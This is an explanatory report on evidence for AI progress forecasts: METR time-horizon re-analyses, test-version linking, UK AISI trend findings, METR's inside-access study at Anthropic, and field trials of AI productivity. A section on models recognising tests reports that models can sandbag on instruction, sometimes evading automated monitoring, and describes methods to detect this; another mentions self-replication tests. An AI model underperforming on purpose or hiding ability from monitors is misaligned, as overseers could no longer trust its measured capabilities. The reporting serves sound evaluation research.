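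A second version of the model gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around the curve. It also accounts for the similarity between repeated runs. In METR's data, a system's attempts at a task all have the same result 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent if the runs were independent. Six runs on one task are therefore much weaker evidence than one run on each of six tasks.

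A flexible curve has an automatic advantage on the data it was fitted to, so Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five batches and predicted the results in each batch using models fitted to the other four. They kept similar tasks in the same batch so that no model was tested on near-copies of the tasks it was fitted to.

They scored the predictions with four formulas that penalize confident mistakes. One of them, the Brier score, squares the gap between prediction and result, so a 90 percent prediction of success gets a penalty of 0.01 if the system succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. They combined each formula with three ways of weighting the tasks, and both of their models beat the straight line in all 12 comparisons. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4. For most individual systems, the difference could be due to chance.

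The fitted curve is nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. This matters for METR's trend since 2023 because it starts with GPT-4 at about four minutes and passes through the flat stretch.

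Some of the human times may be wrong. For 29 percent of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian accept all the times as given, so they cannot rule out that timing errors account for part of the curve's shape.

They do not dispute the exponential trend. Their models do not use release dates, and when they plotted each system's ability (*α*) on a suitable scale, the result almost matched METR's chart. METR's figures for GPT-4's generation may be poor estimates of task length but good estimates of ability. The straight and curved versions nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the re-analysis hardly changes the horizons that forecasters now start from.

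### METR's doubts about its newest figures

METR itself has made the largest corrections to recent horizons. Alexander Barry explains one in a March 2026 note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. METR's software had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. This raised the estimated 50 percent horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, so progress looked a little faster than it was. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress if horizons double every 131 days.

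Barry then tried other reasonable changes, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the main example because it was closest to the limit of METR's tasks:

| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count all tasks under 15 minutes as successes | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7.2 hours |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for errors | 5.3 hours |

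The 9-hour result is odd because better performance gives a shorter horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, so the fitted curve has to be shallow. A shallow curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length, and METR had no tasks over 30 hours to pull the curve down earlier.

The public tasks matter because they include five long machine-learning projects on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

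The adjustment for human times is the least certain. Barry estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too high. Barry added errors to the data, which made the horizon grow, and then extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizon without errors. The reduction in the horizon could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent by this method.

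Other corrections would lengthen the horizons. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, though their attempts suggest that the task takes longer than the times of those who succeeded indicate. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A panel that applied only Barry's adjustments would probably make the horizons too short.

At a doubling time of 131 days, even the lowest figure in the table would put Opus 4.6 only about five months behind its published position. The adjustment for human times can have a larger effect on the estimated growth rate, because it hardly changes the horizons of older models. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the published horizon grew from 3.6 to 12 hours, doubling about every three and a half months. If Opus 4.6's horizon was really 7.6 hours, the doubling time was five and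 a half months. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but any estimate of the latest rate depends heavily on a few recent models.

*Clarifying limitations of time horizon* is a January 2026 note for METR by Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's 2025 paper. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true time horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He also shares a colleague's concern that errors in the times assigned to the longest tasks may have distorted the apparent speed-up in 2025.

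### Why two versions of a test need the same systems

When METR expanded its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Suppose one model has a horizon of two hours on the old suite and a later model has a horizon of five hours on the new one. The later model may be better, or the new suite may produce longer horizons for all models. To tell which, someone has to run the same model on both suites, so that only the test changes.

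One such system is not enough, however. If its horizon rises from 60 to 90 minutes, the new version may lengthen every horizon by half, which would leave the doubling time as it was. Or it may lengthen long horizons and shorten short ones, which would make progress look faster. Telling these apart takes several systems of very different ability. Costa uses seven and fits a line:

log2(new horizon) = *a* + *b* · log2(old horizon)

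If the slope *b* is 1, all horizons change by the same factor. Costa estimates a slope of 1.206, with a 95 percent interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so the new version increases the ratios between horizons. If one system's horizon was eight times another's on the old version, it would be about 12 times as long on the new one. Dividing 165 days by 1.206 gives 137, so a slope of this size would explain most of the drop to 131.

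The stretch seems to come mainly from two old models. METR (2026) published horizons on both the old and new suites for seven leading systems. A line through those seven pairs has a slope of about 1.26, close to Costa's. Without the two GPT-4 models, the slope is about 1.03, which is almost no stretch. An estimate from five systems is very rough, but GPT-4's old horizons of 5 and 9 minutes are in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that task length barely affects difficulty. If a model does about equally well on 4-minute and 20-minute tasks, revising a few tasks can change its horizon a lot.

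Costa calculates that seven systems give an 80 percent chance of detecting a stretch only if it is at least around 25 percent. Each horizon contains chance error, which makes the slope too uncertain to reveal smaller stretches reliably. Detecting a 10 percent stretch would take about 31 systems for METR's test, and about 23 for a similar link between MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A 10 percent stretch would turn a doubling time of 165 days into 150, so a panel could easily mistake a change of test for a modest speed-up.

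These numbers apply if the extra systems are as noisy and as similar to one another as the existing ones. Testers who deliberately chose very weak and very strong systems could use fewer. METR re-measured 14 models on the new version, so a better link than Costa's may already be possible. Some of the other models were no longer publicly available, so Costa recommends keeping a fixed set of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and running them on every new version of a test.

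The scale used for the scores can also affect whether any distortion appears. For the same six systems on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the slope is 1.31 in percentages but 0.98 on the logit scale. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and demands more reasoning, so Costa treats this comparison as a stress test and does not claim that the two tests measure the same ability.

Kinniment and colleagues revised METR's tasks again for the November 2026 update, so comparing its 3.6-month doubling time with the earlier figures requires another link, from version 1.1 to the new suite.

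### Only seven systems with both numbers

To estimate how a slowdown in computing would affect task length, a forecaster needs the training compute and the time horizon of the same systems. Costa collected records on 62 systems up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 43 had compute estimates and 26 had METR horizons, but only seven had both.

The missing data differ between open-weight and closed models. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate but no horizon, while 26 of the 27 closed systems have a horizon and most lack a compute estimate. Seven systems have both, none of them from 2026. A forecaster could fit a line to these seven, but would have to assume that it still holds for newer models whose compute is secret. Developers may also have changed their training methods, data and computing budgets over the same period, so the line would not show how much of the progress came from compute.

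Costa's count somewhat understates what is available. The update log on METR's results page lists several open-weight models from 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. They are probably missing from the count because Costa used only results from version 1.1 of the test. Adding them would give the forecaster more systems with both numbers, but their results are on the old scale, so the forecaster would again have to link the versions.

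Costa chose the 62 systems partly because they had the records the analysis needed, and names four others missing from the sample, so the percentages describe only these 62. The developers may have much better data and be able to make forecasts that outsiders cannot.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a separate project, supports the finding that developers disclose little about compute. It scores companies on 100 indicators of openness, and training compute was among the subjects they disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. For example, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model, and Google was late with its documentation for Gemini 2.5.

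The drop from 58 to 40 has the same weakness as METR's change of version. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several old ones stricter and scored some companies for the first time. Part of the decline may therefore come from a harder test and a different group of companies. The evidence that companies were secretive about compute in 2025 is much stronger than the evidence about how quickly they became secretive.

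### How many independent sources there are

Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 come from METR. Costa calculates an effective number of sources by squaring each source's share of the results, adding the squares, and dividing 1 by the total. This formula gives 4 for four equal sources, but 1.85 for the audit's 16 sources, because METR supplies nearly three-quarters of the results.

That figure probably exaggerates METR's dominance. METR publishes both a 50 and an 80 percent horizon, so 26 systems with both would give exactly 52 results. If each system counted once, METR's share would be 26 out of 45, or 58 percent. Costa also chose the systems for an analysis that needed METR's data, so METR's share was bound to be large.

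But counting both horizons overstates how much evidence there is, because METR reads them off the same fitted curve. Kwa points out in a note for METR that they are not fully independent. Each curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on hard tasks can even lower the 80 percent horizon.

### Which forecasts this affects

The long-run trend is the most robust finding. In ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time. Still, past data give good support to a forecast that the software tasks AI can complete will keep getting much longer for another year.

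The recent rate is less certain because it depends on the version of the test and how the analysis handles a few leading models. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1 months. Moss says this range is too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact. A panel forecasting a year ahead should therefore publish a range of rates and name the version of the test.

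Forecasts for several years ahead are the most uncertain. Moss fitted four kinds of curve to METR's data and found that they matched the past data equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR's data also cannot show whether there is another flat stretch beyond 30 hours, where difficulty barely rises with task length. If month-long tasks turn out to be little harder for AI than week-long ones, horizons will suddenly grow much faster without any matching jump in ability. If they are much harder, horizons will seem to stall while models keep improving. As an example of how much such assumptions matter, Kwa cites an AI Futures Project forecasting model in which changing how quickly successive doublings get easier moves the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

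Conditional forecasts that link task length to training compute have the weakest support because they are based on a few older systems. The International AI Safety Report's outlook for 2030 avoids this problem because it does not use compute to predict task length.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI has equal units. Each degree on a thermometer means the same amount of extra heat, but nobody can show that each doubling means the same improvement in AI. The flat stretch in METR's data is an example. The objection undermines statements such as "AI is improving exponentially", which depend on the choice of scale. It affects much less a forecast that the best model will reach a 167-hour horizon on a named set of tasks by a certain date, because testers can check that without knowing how much the model has improved in general.

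## Testing with inside access: the UK AI Security Institute and METR at Anthropic

Outsiders who re-analyze published results cannot see what developers keep private, such as the training compute of closed models or the scores of unreleased ones. Two organizations have had more access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run its own tests on frontier models since November 2023. In the autumn of 2026, a METR team worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and used internal data to estimate how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

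### The UK institute's tests

For two years AISI mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI first described the trends publicly in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which came out in December 2025 and focuses on language models released between 2022 and October 2025.

The tests mainly cover hacking, chemistry and biology, and working without supervision. The simplest are question sets that a computer marks. More realistic tests require a model to write instructions for a laboratory experiment or find its way through a simulated computer network. AISI usually runs each model ten times on a task, and its charts show the best result to date.

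| Test | Human comparison | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | People with under a year's experience | Under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% success |
| Software tasks of an hour or more | Experts' estimates of the time needed | Under 5% success (late 2023) | Over 40% success |
| Length of cyber tasks at 50% success | Experts' estimates of the time needed | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
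| Open-ended biology questions | PhD holders or equivalent | 40% below the experts (2022) | 60% above the experts |

In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level cyber tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience.

The biology result is relative to the experts' score. The experts scored 38 percent on these questions, so a model that does 60 percent better scores about 61 percent. On questions about troubleshooting biology experiments, the experts scored 44 percent and the best models scored almost 90 percent higher, or a little over 80 percent. Other AI models grade the troubleshooting answers, and AISI is still developing ways to check how well they grade.

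Experts estimated how long a person would need for the cyber and software tasks. By these estimates, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubled roughly every eight months. AISI treats eight months as an upper bound, so the true growth may be faster. METR's first estimate of the doubling time for software tasks was seven months. This agreement is useful because much of the public evidence on task length comes from METR. AISI used METR's method on its own tasks, so a few errors in METR's task times could not have produced both trends, though a flaw in the method could have.

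Models do worse when they have to complete a whole job. AISI set up a network of computers where a model has to find nine hidden pieces of text, each marking a step in an attack. In the results for the first three, models increasingly found the easiest one but rarely the other two. On 11 simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers, the best success rate rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent in summer 2025, but models were much better at the early stages than the later ones. Even a model that managed each of four stages 60 percent of the time would complete all four only 13 percent of the time, if the stages were independent.

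AISI also tests safeguards by measuring how long experts take to get around them. That time rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart, though AISI eventually broke through the safeguards of every system it tested.

The institute states that its report "should not be read as a forecast". It says the trend could plausibly lead to artificial general intelligence in the coming years, but gives no date or probability that anyone could check.

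### What outsiders can repeat

AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks because they could help someone misuse AI. It developed its chemistry and biology questions privately, so an outsider who doubts the biology result can't put the same questions to the same models. Keeping the questions private also reduces the risk that models have seen them in training.

Some of the methods are public. AISI has released Inspect Cyber, its framework for building and running cyber tests, and a paper on the self-replication tests. Another institute could use them to write new tasks and see whether it finds a similar trend. This would take more work than rerunning AISI's tasks but would be a better check, because new tasks would not repeat any faults in the old ones.

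### How much depends on the testers

Even a government institute with access to the models can underestimate them. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools they gave a leading model for cyber tasks, and its success rate on a development set rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Their best setup reached a 25 percent success rate with only about 13 percent of the tokens that an unimproved setup needed.

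A better scaffold can improve performance more than a new generation of models does. On the public coding benchmark SWE-bench, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent in late 2024. New models with a basic scaffold did worse than the previous generation's best agent. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark is close to saturation.

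A trend line can therefore mix progress in the model with progress in its scaffolding. If a score rises by 15 points in a year and 10 of them come from better scaffolding, the model itself has improved by only 5. Users benefit from all 15, but a forecaster who expects another 15 next year is assuming that the testers will find another large improvement in scaffolding. Running last year's model with this year's scaffold would separate the two effects, as long as the old model is still available.

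### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness alone can spoil a test of how a model behaves, since good behavior by a model that knows it is being tested is weak evidence of good behavior afterwards. It spoils a test of ability only if the model also holds back, which researchers call sandbagging.

When AISI published its report, researchers had not yet caught a model sandbagging without being told to. But models could sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to escape automated monitoring, and AISI found this even in open-weight models several generations behind the frontier. The lack of observed cases is therefore reassuring only to the extent that researchers can detect sandbagging.

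AISI tried two such methods. The first examines a model's answers and written reasoning, and the second looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. On small models, the second method worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while the first method became less accurate as tasks got harder. On a larger model that had to use tools, both became less accurate, perhaps because honest mistakes can look like deliberate ones. AISI expects written reasoning to become less useful if future models record fewer of their steps.

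If newer models hide more of their ability than older ones did, a curve of measured capability over time will be too flat, and its most recent points will have the largest errors. Inside access can help because testers can't use the internal method on a closed model unless they can look inside it.

### METR's access to Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive this access. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because details of compute and training are commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see such information and publish their conclusions about the risks.

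Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and office space, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Under the terms reported by Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, they get roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures, and METR may publicly say whether it considers a redaction justified.

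METR's study of research speed-up began on 12 August, two months before this announcement. METR states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study, a broader right than it had under the October terms. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. The study is therefore a poor guide to what evaluators could publish under the October terms.

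According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

### How METR reached a factor of two

The published estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models that the company has not released. METR estimated that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

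The interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. Under other reasonable analyses, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 (hardly any speed-up) to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the speed-up. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case 1.9 may be a fair estimate for Anthropic.

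The scores also come from Anthropic, so the company's elicitation affects them. If its staff now get more out of each new model than they did in 2024, part of the 1.9 reflects better testing. The benchmarks are increasingly saturated as well.

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR is uncertain how scores on these tasks relate to broader real-world ability. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but left out that the estimate applies only to well-specified tasks.

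The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic document gave about 1.7, and that adding the unreleased models raised this to 1.9. The change is small compared with the interval, but the unreleased models make it harder to explain the public record as a single jump caused by one unusually good model, with no lasting change in pace.

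METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, progress would still be about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

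### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions and say how much they relied on redacted material. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

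Readers can therefore check some of the reasoning about the index, but they have to take METR's word that the rest of the evidence supports the conclusion. Even full publication might not settle whether it does. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic also stopped METR partway through a planned check of how the company divides its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion.

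*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI in its public risk report in August, but put it at less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with these figures, but readers without inside access could not tell from it how close the estimates were to two.

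That matters because a factor of two is part of the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation must be a plausible cause. Cotra did not work on METR's study or see the unredacted version, but she concludes from the public report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The index's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the index alone cannot show whether the true factor is above or below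 two.

### What a speed-up does to a forecast

When progress speeds up, a forecast based on its long-run average will be too low. If progress ran at a rate of 1 for the 19 months to October 2025 and at 1.9 for the next 12, the average over the whole period is about 1.35. A forecaster who extends that average will predict almost 30 percent less progress than one who extends the current pace.

The cause of the speed-up matters even more. Suppose that progress is now twice as fast as before:

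- If the cause was temporary and the old pace returns, the next three years will bring three years' worth of progress at the old rate.
- If the current pace continues, they will bring six.
- If better models speed up research further, so that the rate is 2 in the first year, 4 in the second and 8 in the third, they will bring fourteen.

All three possibilities start from the same current measurement. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which makes the first possibility look less likely. But Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the evidence that would best help them choose between these forecasts.

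### Access and independence

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, an essay published in September, before the study, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and argues that an accountant with such ties to a company could not audit it. METR takes no cash from developers but accepts tokens, their main product. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have given it access and tokens. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

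The objection that access can be revoked is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators' practice of placing inspectors in large banks, but a bank cannot remove those inspectors. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Readers of METR's published criticisms cannot tell whether it withheld others.

METR's record is still better than one would expect from Gyges's essay. It disclosed the cancelled check and the scale of the redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to revise the public text in line with the second.

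The direction of any bias is also unclear. A large speed-up supports Amodei's public argument that AI is increasingly building its own successors and that the industry should slow down, but it also makes the wording of Anthropic's August report look too reassuring. Mowshowitz writes that the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which is some evidence that they had not decided on the result in advance.

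Without access, the public would have had only the August statement and estimates from outside data. METR's study is a clear improvement, but a panel should treat it as the judgment of one well-informed team, not as a measurement others have confirmed. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. A second team could analyze the same internal data without knowing METR's answer, which would help catch mistakes but leave Anthropic in control of the access. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full report. Lawmakers could then examine the redacted evidence without Anthropic's permission, even if the public never saw it.

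## Field trials: whether better scores mean better work

METR could estimate how fast Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising, but was unsure what the scores implied about broader ability. Field trials can help, because they compare how people do real work with and without AI. They test more than construct validity (whether a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure), since a model can have that ability and still be little help to the person using it.

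### Programmers who expected to save time

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers. They listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on large public software projects, where they had worked for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

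The participants expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with it. Afterwards they still thought AI had saved them 20 percent of their time. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a saving of 39 percent, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38 percent.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. For example, the programmers knew their projects so well that AI could add little, and they accepted less than 44 percent of the code it generated. The result is therefore weak evidence about people working on small new programs or unfamiliar code, where AI may already have saved time.

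METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these estimates in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New programmers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

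METR considers the newer figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, between 30 and 50 percent said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed tasks where AI probably helps most, and METR thinks its estimates are likely too low. The work also became hard to time because some programmers did other things while an AI agent was running.

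An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speed-up of about 20 percent using assumptions chosen to favor AI. The true figure could still be higher, because nobody timed the missing tasks.

The first trial had the same problem to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The slowdown in early 2025 may therefore have been smaller than 19 percent across all of the programmers' work.

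METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials that give everyone fixed tasks. It could also assign each person to work either with or without AI throughout, but then even more people might refuse to take part. Surveys are cheaper, and METR (2026) calls them "flawed but useful". In the first trial, for example, the programmers' own estimate missed the measured result by 39 percentage points.

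### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Another way to check a score is to have someone judge the same output by the standards of real work. METR (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified, which uses automatic tests to determine whether a model has fixed a software problem. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

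The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some had bugs or broke other code, and others were too poorly written for the project.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68 percent of these. METR therefore treats 68 percent as a full score, so a model with 34 percent of its fixes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were still 24 points lower than their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7.

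For forecasting, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is therefore good evidence that the benchmark overstated how useful these models were, but weak evidence that it overstated how fast they were improving.

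The models also had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a fix after the maintainer's comments. OpenAI points out that automatic tests can also be too strict and reject good solutions, because programmers wrote the tests to check one specific change. METR looked for this in fixes for 27 problems and found it in one.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

By 2025, the best models were outscoring PhD-level experts on AISI's written biology questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models could help beginners do laboratory work.

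The trial enrolled 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters off, and 76 could use only the internet. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, which represented steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

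Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not significant, but nine successes are too few to rule out a large effect. The 95 percent interval runs from a three-quarters reduction in the success rate with AI to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the much lower rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

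Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69 percent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

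Before they knew the results, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 27 percent of beginners would complete the core tasks with AI and 12 percent without it. They overestimated how many would succeed in each group and how much AI would help.

AI made a much larger difference in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where novices answered written questions and did biology tasks on a computer. With AI, their accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The exception was a long-form test about viruses, on which novices with and without AI scored about the same. The two studies had different participants and tasks, so 3.4 and 1.4 are only roughly comparable.

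Laboratory work depends on manual skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences, which a beginner may not notice. But trained users might have got more out of the models than the participants did. 40 percent of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine.

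### Office work and the cost of checking it

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. For 220 of these, other professionals compared the AI's work with a person's without being told which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the person in 47.6 percent of comparisons. These judgments are partly a matter of taste, and two experts agreed only 71 percent of the time.

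Matching a professional half the time does not halve the work, because someone has to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time needed if a person tries the model once and redoes the task whenever the result is not good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) · *H*

On average, a person needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the model's result. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and had a win rate of 39 percent. If a person reviews every result and redoes the task whenever the model doesn't win, the expected time is about 360 minutes per task. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as a person but would have saved only 11 percent of the person's time.

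By the same formula, a model saves no time until it wins about 28 percent of comparisons. GPT-4o, at 12.5 percent, would have made the work slower. A benchmark score can therefore rise for years before the model saves any time. After that, the savings grow quickly, reaching 32 percent at a win rate of 60 percent and 52 percent at a win rate of 80 percent.

These figures are rough. The formula assumes that people throw away all losing work, though experts considered much of GPT-5's losing work usable. It also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes, and experts rated about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic.

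Scores have risen a lot since then. On a leaderboard by Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI, five models from 2026 score between 79 and 86 percent on the public GDPval tasks. The same models score between 58 and 65 percent on Mercor's own extended set. The new tasks may be harder, but that alone would not explain why Fable 5 comes last of the five on the public tasks and first on the new ones. Some developers may have tuned their models to the public tasks. Mercor's scores may also not be win rates like OpenAI's, so they should not be used directly in the formula.

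GDPval also gives the model all the information it needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it had to work out what was missing.

The Remote Labor Index is a stricter test. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, such as animations, architectural designs and web apps, and counts a success only if the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes this as the quality that "a paying client would actually accept". According to Import AI (2026), the best success rate rose from 2.5 percent (6 projects) in October 2025 to 16.1 percent (about 39 projects) in July 2026.

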